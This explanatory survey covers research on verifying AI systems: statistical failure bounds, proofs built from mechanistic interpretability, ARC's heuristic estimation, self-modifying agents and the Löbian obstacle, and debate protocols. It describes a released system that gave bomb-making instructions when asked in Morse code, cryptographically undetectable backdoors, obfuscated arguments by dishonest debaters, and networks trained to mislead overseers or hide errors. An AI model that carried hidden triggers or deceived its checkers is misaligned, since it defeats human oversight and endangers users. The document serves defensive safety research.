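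*Lumos* (2025) is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts, such as questions about driving scenes. A program draws prompts independently from this distribution, tests the model on them and calculates a statistical limit on the failure rate. If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate over that distribution is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such tests. *Lumos* can also combine sampling with a verifier for single prompts to certify how well a model protects private information.

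An attacker can choose prompts from outside the distribution of ordinary users' prompts. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a conference statement of research priorities, describes an AI system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after its release. A distribution of ordinary English questions would almost never include such a prompt, so a certificate based on those questions could be valid and still give no protection against the attack. The *Singapore Consensus* concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still describes verification of neural networks in general as an open problem.

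## Showing that a trained network has no hidden behaviour

A hidden trigger is a rare input that makes a network do something its users would never accept. The AI system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code had one. An attacker may plant a trigger, or training may produce one by accident. A proof that a network has no trigger must cover every possible input, and the verifiers in the last section cannot do this for large networks.

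Those verifiers work from the weights without any account of what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to determine from the weights which algorithm a trained network uses. A proof could then follow that algorithm instead of checking every case.

### Proofs based on how a network works

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run a network on all of them and compare the result with proofs that need less computation. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

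Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number in the input a weight and combines the numbers according to those weights. The researchers found that raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and that the network then copies the most heavily weighted number into its answer. For the input 20, 45, 7, 31, almost all the weight goes to 45. The input 44, 44, 45, 44 is harder because 45 gets only about 53 per cent of the weight and the three 44s share the rest.

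Every proof in the study gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all inputs. It consists of a program that computes the bound from the network's weights, a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, and a record of running the program on that network. The argument is short, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

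The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The "cubic" proof checks fewer inputs by using the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average. For the input 5, 9, 30, 12, if the network answers correctly when a second 5 replaces the 9, and when a second 9 replaces the 5, then roughly speaking it must also be correct on the original input. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

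Proofs that use less computation don't check every combination of three numbers. They check two at a time and assume the worst about the rest, which loses precision in the same way as interval arithmetic. If one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10, adding the two lowest values gives −10, although the true sum is always 0. The researchers reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other before taking the two minimums, which gives the exact answer in this example.

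| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages between parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified versions of two of the network's matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest limits on the resulting errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

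The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Going below cubic reduces the guaranteed accuracy far more and saves much less computation. The study also found that, among proofs of the same kind and length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that matched the researchers' simplified description more closely. This is some evidence that understanding a network better leads to better proofs.

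Later work turned the method into a general test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes converting a proposed account of how a network works into a program that computes a bound. A tight bound indicates that the account is accurate, and a short computation indicates that it is simple. The original networks had only one layer and lacked the feed-forward blocks found in ordinary language models, so success on them is weak evidence that the method would work on those larger models.

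### Why it is hard to prove that structure is absent

Gross and colleagues identified an obstacle that is likely to get worse in larger networks. One simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, almost entirely describes the matrix that determines the attention weights. This matrix is the product of several smaller matrices. When the researchers simplified each one separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

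Suppose a calculation has 10,000 error terms, each equal to 0.001 or −0.001. If the signs follow no pattern, the total is usually around 0.1 in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total as large as 10. A proof of a smaller limit has to show that the positive and negative terms partly cancel, and often the only known way to show this is to compute the whole sum.

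The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof must cover every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. For example, suppose one neuron detects curves in an image and passes a signal to a second curve detector. To prove that the second neuron responds to curves, we'd have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal.

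Mathematicians face the same difficulty. The digits of π look random, and each digit seems to appear a tenth of the time, but nobody has proved this. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. This has held for every number anyone has tried. There is also a good informal reason to expect it, because the halvings outweigh the triplings on average if odd and even numbers turn up without any pattern. But a proof would have to rule out every exceptional pattern, and some natural generalisations of the problem are undecidable.

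ARC's conclusion is a judgement about what will scale, and no theorem supports it for neural networks in general. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, as the last section described, but this makes them less accurate. The comparison with π is most convincing for networks that nobody designed to be verified, including today's large language models.

### Replacing a bound with an estimate

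ARC proposes to assume that structure is absent unless someone points it out. A **heuristic explanation** is a best guess made in this way. For the digits of π, the best guess is that each digit appears one tenth of the time. For the four-number transformers, ARC estimated accuracy by approximating the errors that the cubic proof had bounded. These estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

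The conclusion of a heuristic explanation can change when new structure is discovered. ARC's 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that classifies an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million cubed, or 10⁻¹⁸. That rate is too low to measure by running the system on random inputs, but about three million runs would give a rough estimate for each condition, and multiplying the three estimates would give the probability of a catastrophe.

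Without assuming independence, we can prove only that the probability is at most one in a million. This bound is a trillion times higher than the estimate, but it remains true whatever anyone discovers later. If the three conditions always occur together, the real probability equals this bound. Someone who wanted to hide a dangerous behaviour would have good reason to create such a correlation.

### Counting surprise in bits

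A heuristic explanation is not a proof, so ARC needed another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. **Surprise accounting** adds the surprise of the explanation, which counts the features it has to specify, to the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation. Both are measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit.

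ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs go into a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

1. **No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each carries one bit. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
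2. **The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so pointing this out costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits. The total is about 107.25.
3. **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** The two halves have 15 pairs of corresponding wires. In the 8 pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other 7, either both have one or neither does. Pointing this out costs 15 more bits. It makes corresponding wires tend to disagree, although the tendency halves with each layer if we assume that the AND and OR gates are random. At the final gate the correlation is −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. The total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.
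4. **The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. This costs 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The output is now certain to be TRUE, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The last explanation is also a proof, by induction over the layers. Corresponding wires start with opposite values, because exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate. If an AND gate receives a and b, it outputs "a and b". The matching OR gate receives "not a" and "not b" and outputs "not a or not b", which is the opposite. A NOT gate on both wires, or on neither, keeps them opposite. The final OR gate therefore receives a value and its negation, so it always outputs true. The proof doesn't require checking individual inputs, and it would work just as well for a circuit of the same kind with a thousand inputs.

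The explanations in steps 2 and 3 are consistent with a circuit that sometimes outputs FALSE, so neither is a proof. Step 4 depends on step 3, but step 3 reduces the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by adjusting them to reduce this total, and such a search would be guided only very weakly towards step 3.

For some systems the best explanation may never become a proof. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which thoroughly scrambles its input, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

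### The no-coincidence principle

A heuristic estimate is useful only if someone can find the structure that would correct it. ARC relies on the **no-coincidence principle**, the conjecture that there is a structural reason for any event that is extremely unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument. One of its examples is a random reversible circuit, built from gates whose effects can all be undone, that returns every input unchanged. If a three-bit circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of the eight possible inputs, the chance of this would be 1 in 40,320. The chance quickly becomes negligible for larger circuits. Anyone who found a large circuit like this would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first.

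If the principle is true, a network whose behaviour differs greatly from its estimate must contain structure that explains the difference. But the principle is an informal conjecture, and even if it is true, a developer would still have to find the explanation.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC gave its programme a more measurable goal. To estimate how often a network does something, the usual method is to run it on random inputs and take the average. With 1/ε² samples, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the network's output. ARC's **matching sampling principle** is the conjecture that, for every network design, there is an estimator that satisfies these conditions:

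- For any weights, it receives an explanation of the network that is at most about as long as the list of weights.
- It takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² samples.
- Its expected squared error is no greater than that of sampling.
- It is "mechanistic", which means that it never assumes that the cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has.

The estimator could be accurate only because the explanation contains the right answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over that choice.

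The last condition is the one that matters for hidden behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, and the only available explanation suggests an average of 0 over all inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate to 1 for those hundred inputs and leave it at 0 for the rest. Good behaviour in every test therefore doesn't improve the mechanistic estimate for untested inputs, unless the network's structure gives a reason why it should.

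In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved the goal for one class of networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and estimates averages, correlations and higher-order statistics for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. Unlike the ranges in bound propagation, these estimates are not guaranteed limits.

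For networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the researchers proved that the method reaches a sufficiently small target error ε in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons in a layer. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the method often takes longer to run than sampling.

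The results for rare events are more relevant to hidden behaviour. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

All these guarantees require random weights, and a network with random weights hasn't learned any behaviour that could be hidden. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because training starts from random weights, and the inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation after every training step. ARC does not have such a method. When it announced a public contest in 2026 to improve the estimates for random networks, ARC acknowledged that good estimates are hard to get even for tiny trained networks.

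One of ARC's researchers describes other gaps in a 2026 overview of its work. Nobody has a precise definition of "mechanistic" or a general way to write down a network's structure. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into a better estimate, and calls continued failure on simple examples a potential "huge red flag".

Another objection is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model often writes "Obama" after "Barack" because its training text did, and analysing the weights cannot explain why the text was like that. An explanation must therefore take some regularities in the data as given. But if it also took "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it would assume what it was supposed to establish. The overview's answer is that training may have shaped the network to mislead us, but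 nothing has shaped the outside world that way, so we can safely learn about the data from samples as long as we analyse the network mechanistically. ARC has done little work on putting this distinction into practice.

The estimator also doesn't check ARC's explanations, which is an important difference from the certificates in earlier sections. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC argues that checking is unnecessary if a trusted process builds the explanation during training. Checking could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which is in the billions for a large language model.

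### What it would take to exclude a trigger

A network M has no hidden trigger if, for every input x in some set X, the output M(x) is not in a set B of unacceptable outputs. For the four-number transformers, X contains 16.8 million inputs and B contains every wrong answer. For a chatbot, X could be all prompts up to a certain length, but somebody would have to define B.

A bound on average accuracy is far too weak to show that a network has no hidden behaviour. The cubic proof guarantees 95.31 per cent accuracy, so the network could still get up to about 787,000 inputs wrong, and any of those inputs could be a trigger. A single trigger would lower accuracy by only 0.000006 percentage points. Brute force finds every error in these small networks, but a language model has too many possible prompts to check.

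A network with a low estimated probability of catastrophe can still have a hidden trigger, since attackers don't choose prompts as ordinary users do. ARC plans to search for the distribution of inputs that makes a catastrophe most likely, estimate the probability under that distribution, and train the network to reduce it. This would make the estimate much more relevant to attacks, but unlike a proof, the result would depend on how good the search is.

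### Backdoors that nobody can find

Some triggers may be impossible to find in practice, even for someone who has all the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get whatever decision it wants on any application by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. To anyone without the key, the classifier seems normal.

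The researchers proved two main results, which differ in what the bank is able to inspect:

- **The bank can only run the classifier.** A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier in such a way that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **The bank has the weights and the training data.** For certain training methods, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a network with a backdoor from an honestly trained one, even if the trainer also reveals the random numbers it claims to have used. For a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For a type of ReLU network with one hidden layer, it assumes that it is hard to find a large group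 of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

These assumptions are unproved but standard in cryptography, and much of the field depends on similar ones.

The result about weights limits what any efficient verifier can do. Suppose an efficient program certified some finished networks as free of backdoors and never certified one that had a backdoor. If it certified a reasonable share of the honest networks produced by one of these training methods, it would distinguish them from the dishonest ones, which the theorem rules out. The program must therefore reject almost all the honest networks as well. The NP-completeness result in the last section left open the possibility that only unusual networks were hard to verify, but here no efficient program can distinguish the hard cases from the normal output of a training method.

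The theorem's result about weights covers particular training methods with simple networks and concerns a malicious trainer, so it does not show that every network is impossible to verify. It also doesn't apply to a method that produces each network with a valid certificate, since a network with a backdoor could not have one. For example, the robustness proofs in the last section rule out any backdoor that works by changing a verified image by ε or less.

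### Defences that remain

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several defences that do not involve detecting the backdoor. One is for the bank to train the network a little longer, in the hope of damaging the backdoor. This is unreliable, because they showed that a trainer can build backdoors that survive it.

The bank could also add random noise to each application before classifying it, much as randomised smoothing does, so that a small, carefully chosen change no longer has a predictable effect. This requires the bank to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design the backdoor to withstand it, and enough noise to defeat any backdoor might make the classifier useless.

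A third possibility is to verify the training instead of the network. The trainer would supply a proof that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, with random numbers supplied by the bank or generated jointly so that neither side could control them. This removes the trainer's opportunity to tamper, but producing the proof takes far more work than the training. This approach is also much harder to apply when the bank is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because there is then no agreed algorithm to check against.

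ARC has reached a similar view for a different reason. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, no analysis of the finished network could explain it, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it. Someone who downloads a network without such a record could not use this approach.

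A proof that the network was trained correctly would also not rule out every trigger. If the agreed data contained poisoned examples, such as loan applications with an unusual postcode that were always marked "approve", running the algorithm correctly could teach the network to approve applications with that postcode. The proof would also not rule out hidden behaviour that the algorithm produces without anyone intending it.

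## AI systems that check or build other AI systems

A proof about one AI system does not cover the systems it helps to build. To cover a series of systems, we can try another induction. If the first system is safe, and every safe system builds or approves only safe successors, then every system in the series is safe.

Suppose the shopping agent may replace its own program, but only with one that it can prove will keep spending within 10. If the new program compares s + p + a with the limit before each reservation and can never change its own code, the proof is the same short induction as before. But if the new program may also replace itself under the same rule, the original program must prove that every replacement the new program ever accepts will stay within the limit. The original program hasn't seen those replacements, so it has to rely on the new program's proofs about them.

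Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, uses "tiling" to describe agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern. The most straightforward design for such agents conflicts with a theorem of mathematical logic, a conflict known as the Löbian obstacle.

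### Where the agent would have to trust its own proofs

Let T be the proof system that both parent and successor use, and let Prov(X) mean "T proves X". T must be able to express basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem, as stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), is:

If T proves "Prov(X) → X", then T proves X.

So T can prove "if I prove X, then X is true" only for statements X that it can prove anyway.

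Take any program N that the successor might install, and let X be "N stays within the budget". The parent can use the successor's rule to prove "if the successor installs N, then T proves X". But it needs to prove "if the successor installs N, then X". That also requires "Prov(X) → X", so the parent would have to assume that what its own proof system proves is true.

If N would overspend and T proves only true statements, then T does not prove X. By Löb's theorem, T does not prove "Prov(X) → X" either. The parent therefore cannot infer X from Prov(X) for every program the successor might consider, and it must reject the successor unless it has another argument. Adding "Prov(X) → X" to T for every X would make T inconsistent, because the case where X is "0 = 1" would let T prove that 0 = 1.

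The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". Any system with enough arithmetic can construct one. Assume that T proves "Prov(X) → X", and reason inside T:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L.
2. L says that if T proves L, then X. Combining this with step 1, T proves X.
3. By the assumption, X is true.
4. We have shown that if T proves L, then X. That is L itself, so T has now proved L.
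5. T can verify that it has proved L, and X follows.

### Ways round the obstacle

The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning, but a series of agents may be safe even if none of them can prove it. Suppose the designers put a proof checker for T in a part of the program that no agent can rewrite, and the rest of the program can be replaced only by code that passes the checker. If the designers accept that everything T proves is true, a simple induction shows that every program in the series stays within the budget. The soundness of T becomes part of the trusted base, and no successor can improve the checker or adopt a stronger proof system. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions such a restriction on which code a machine may rewrite.

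Another approach gives each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T with the added axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But each successor can prove less than the agent that approved it, and after 100 replacements no added axioms are left.

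Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which this decline stops. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a chosen level. But no agent in such a sequence can prove that all the proof systems, including its own, are sound, because by Löb's theorem its own system would then be inconsistent.

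Later work changes the kind of reasoning the agent uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three conditions behind the theorem, corresponding to steps 1, 2 and 5 above, and shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences like L. It offers two logics that avoid this inconsistency, but they describe what an agent knows or believes. Provability in ordinary mathematics still satisfies all three conditions.

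Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties in their successors. Such an agent can approve a successor that is very probably safe, but the small remaining risks may add up over many generations.

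*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a more basic criticism of agents that demand proof. It argues that any proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities for what the world is like, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. This problem with the world model does not depend on Löb's theorem.

### Amplification as an induction over questions

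Induction can also run over the difficulty of questions. Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, produces the training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

Suppose we want a model that can say how many of 1,024 customer reviews ask for a refund:

- **Base case.** Model M₀ can tell whether a single review asks for a refund.
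- **Inductive step.** Suppose model M_k counts correctly in any batch of 2^k reviews. For a batch twice as large, a person gives half to each of two copies of M_k and adds their answers. Developers then train a new model, M_{k+1}, to give the same total directly.

If every step works, M₁₀ counts correctly in batches of 1,024, although no person ever read a whole batch.

The inductive step contains two claims. The first is that a person with reliable assistants answers the harder question correctly. This is easy to prove for addition but unclear for a question such as whether a new law would be wise. The second is that training produces a model that gives the same answers as that person, including on batches that were not in the training data. No method described so far can prove the second claim for a large network.

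### Debate as a walk down a tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a person to judge answers that are too complicated to check in full. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the person decides which is right.

Suppose Alice claims that 312 of the 1,024 reviews ask for a refund. She must also give counts for each half of the reviews that add up to 312, such as 150 and 162. Bob chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice divides it in the same way, and after ten rounds they reach a single review, which the judge reads.

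If Alice's claim about a batch is false, at least one of her two smaller claims must be false, and Bob can choose that one. If he does this at every step, Alice is still defending a false claim when only one review is left. If all her claims are true, Bob can never reach a false one. The judge therefore gets the right answer after reading one review instead of 1,024, provided that whoever is right plays well.

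A judge with limited time can directly check only problems that have fast algorithms, but the same idea works for much harder ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates with a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in the class PSPACE (reported in Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to follow the moves and look at the final position.

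*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits to check a calculation written as a circuit of m simple gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that does not follow from its inputs. For a million gates, the judge reads at most about 23 bits.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) replaces this assumption with two efficiency requirements. The honest debater must not need much more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements must stay fixed however long the computation is. For a legal contract, the judge would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The researchers also proved a version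 in which human judgements are partly random, and they formalised its main theorem in Lean. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and this argument may be far too long.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob's strategy in the review example works only if he knows which half of Alice's claim is false. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can make this impossible to know, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

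*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so he knows that at least one interval contains a factor. Finding out which one would require factoring x, which no known algorithm can do in a reasonable time. So he picks an interval at random, Alice divides it into ten more, and as they repeat this he almost certainly ends up at a true claim.

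Alice doesn't know the factors either. She has turned an easy question into sub-questions that neither of them can answer. The PSPACE theorem still holds, because a Bob with unlimited computing power could factor x, but it gives no assurance about the AI systems that people can build.

### Prover–estimator debate and stability

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover–estimator debate, Alice still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong. At each level, Bob's estimate for a claim is compared with his estimates for its parts, and at the bottom it is compared with a human judgement.

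In the example with x, suppose exactly one of the ten intervals contains the factor that would refute Alice. Bob can say that one of the ten claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice says that 90 per cent is too low for some claim, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Since she cannot tell which claim is false, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

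But Bob could give the same estimates if x really were prime. Each estimate would then be wrong by only 10 percentage points, so Bob could avoid a large penalty even though Alice was right and his conclusion that x is not prime was completely wrong. To rule this out, the researchers require the honest argument to be **ρ-stable**, meaning that if each sub-answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

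The value of ρ depends on how the conclusion follows from the sub-claims. Suppose there are 60 sub-claims, each saying that one published paper supports a certain treatment:

| Rule for the conclusion | Sub-claims that are true | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 must be true | 60 | 60 | 778 million |
| More than half must be true | 31 | 31 | 29 million |
| More than half must be true | 40 | 4 | 1,024 |

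If 40 sub-claims are true, at least 10 of them would have to change to overturn the majority. Choosing those 10 at random changes each of the 40 with probability ¼ and always changes the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion instead requires all 60 sub-claims to be true, changing one at random is enough to overturn it, so ρ = 60.

The main theorem has two parts, for a debate with d levels and q sub-claims at each level:

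- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every sub-question and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward over many questions to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

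Alice can earn the full reward by being honest, so she loses reward if she is often wrong. Only completeness requires stability. An unstable argument may therefore cause the protocol to reject a correct answer, but it does not help a dishonest Alice.

The computation that Bob needs grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each claim. Ten sub-claims give a factor of about a billion, so each claim can have only a few. Another theorem shows that, under certain conditions, when trained debaters have reached an equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1 per cent, she answers more than 95 per cent correctly, but the theorem requires her to have a stable argument, with sub-questions she can answer, for all but about one question in 410,000.

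An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

### A stronger protocol and a limit on all of them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice answers every sub-claim. Bob then checks ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in those answers, and she loses if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on it.

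Suppose Alice says that 40 of the 60 papers support the treatment, when at most 30 do. At least 10 of the 40 must be wrong, so if Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least ¼. For any argument that passes the check, this probability is at least 1/ρ. By induction, with probability at least 1/ρ^d, Alice has either already lost or is still defending a false claim after d levels.

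With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1 in 1,024, and running about 3,070 debates raises the probability to 95 per cent. Checking every branch of the argument would instead take 778 million human judgements. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover–estimator debate only limits errors on average.

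Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual judgements, because it needs a number of them roughly proportional to ρ^d. An argument in which one hidden error can overturn the conclusion, like the one about prime factors, therefore still takes many judgements to check under any such protocol. Debaters can avoid the limit only by finding a more stable argument or by using something they know about how the judgements are made.

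### When the inductive step is only approximately true

An exact induction holds for any number of steps, but if each step can fail, the number of steps matters a great deal. Suppose each of 100 successive AI systems has a 1 per cent chance of producing an unsafe successor. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 100 successors are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of failing and we don't know that the failures are independent, we can only add the probabilities. This gives an upper limit of 100 per cent, so we can't guarantee that the series will ever succeed. It would always fail if exactly one step failed in every run, with each step equally likely to be the one. To guarantee a total failure rate of at most 1 per cent, we need each step to fail at most 0.01 per cent of the time. Knowing that the failures are independent would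 raise the allowed rate for each step only to 0.01005 per cent.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01 per cent, developers would need to run about 30,000 tests without a failure on each new system.

The outcome also depends on what each step does to errors it inherits. Let e be the share of questions that one system answers wrongly, and suppose its successor's share is at most ce + δ, where δ covers new errors:

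- If c is less than 1, the share never rises above δ/(1 − c), provided it starts below that. With c = ½ and δ = 1 per cent, the limit is 2 per cent for any number of steps.
- If c = 1, the limit rises by δ at every step. With δ = 1 per cent, it reaches 100 per cent after 100 steps.
- If c is more than 1, the limit grows exponentially.

The steering example stayed safe because the controller removed part of the old error before each new disturbance, as happens when c = ½. A ρ-stable argument limits the growth of errors but does not remove them, and c can be as large as ρ. With ρ = 4, an error rate of 0.1 per cent at the bottom could grow to 100 per cent in five levels, even without new errors.

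Error correction can prevent this accumulation if each step includes a check that finds and repairs inherited errors. Redundancy can also slow it. Suppose developers build three systems in each generation, and all three follow the majority of the previous three. If each new system has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.03 per cent. Over 100 generations, the total risk is below 3 per cent, compared with 63 per cent with one system per generation. With five systems per generation, it is below 0.1 per cent.

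These figures depend on the systems in each generation being independent. Three systems trained in the same way on the same data may all have the same flaw, which voting would not correct. A check can also fail if an unsafe system can hide its errors.

Chen and colleagues suggest similar redundancy for human judgements, such as taking the majority answer from several people or from several wordings of the question. They also proved that a judge can sometimes manage without a second debater. If a conclusion would still hold when a small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it were wrong, a single AI system with limited computing power can prove it to a judge who checks a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε. If the conclusion depends on every judgement being correct, the judge may have to check them all.

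### What the theorems assume about training

The debate theorems prove that good strategies exist for ideal players, or that certain strategies are in equilibrium, but not that training will find them. For example, the soundness proof for prover–estimator debate constructs Bob's strategy with an algorithm that needs the correct answers at every step. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody could run this algorithm, because computing those answers would take exponential time. The proof therefore shows only that a fairly small Bob exists.

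In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) modelled two debaters who face a series of questions and learn about the judge only from the verdicts. They found problems that debaters cannot learn to solve if they compete, but can learn with a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. Competition is therefore not always the best way to train debaters, even though the earlier theorems depend on it.

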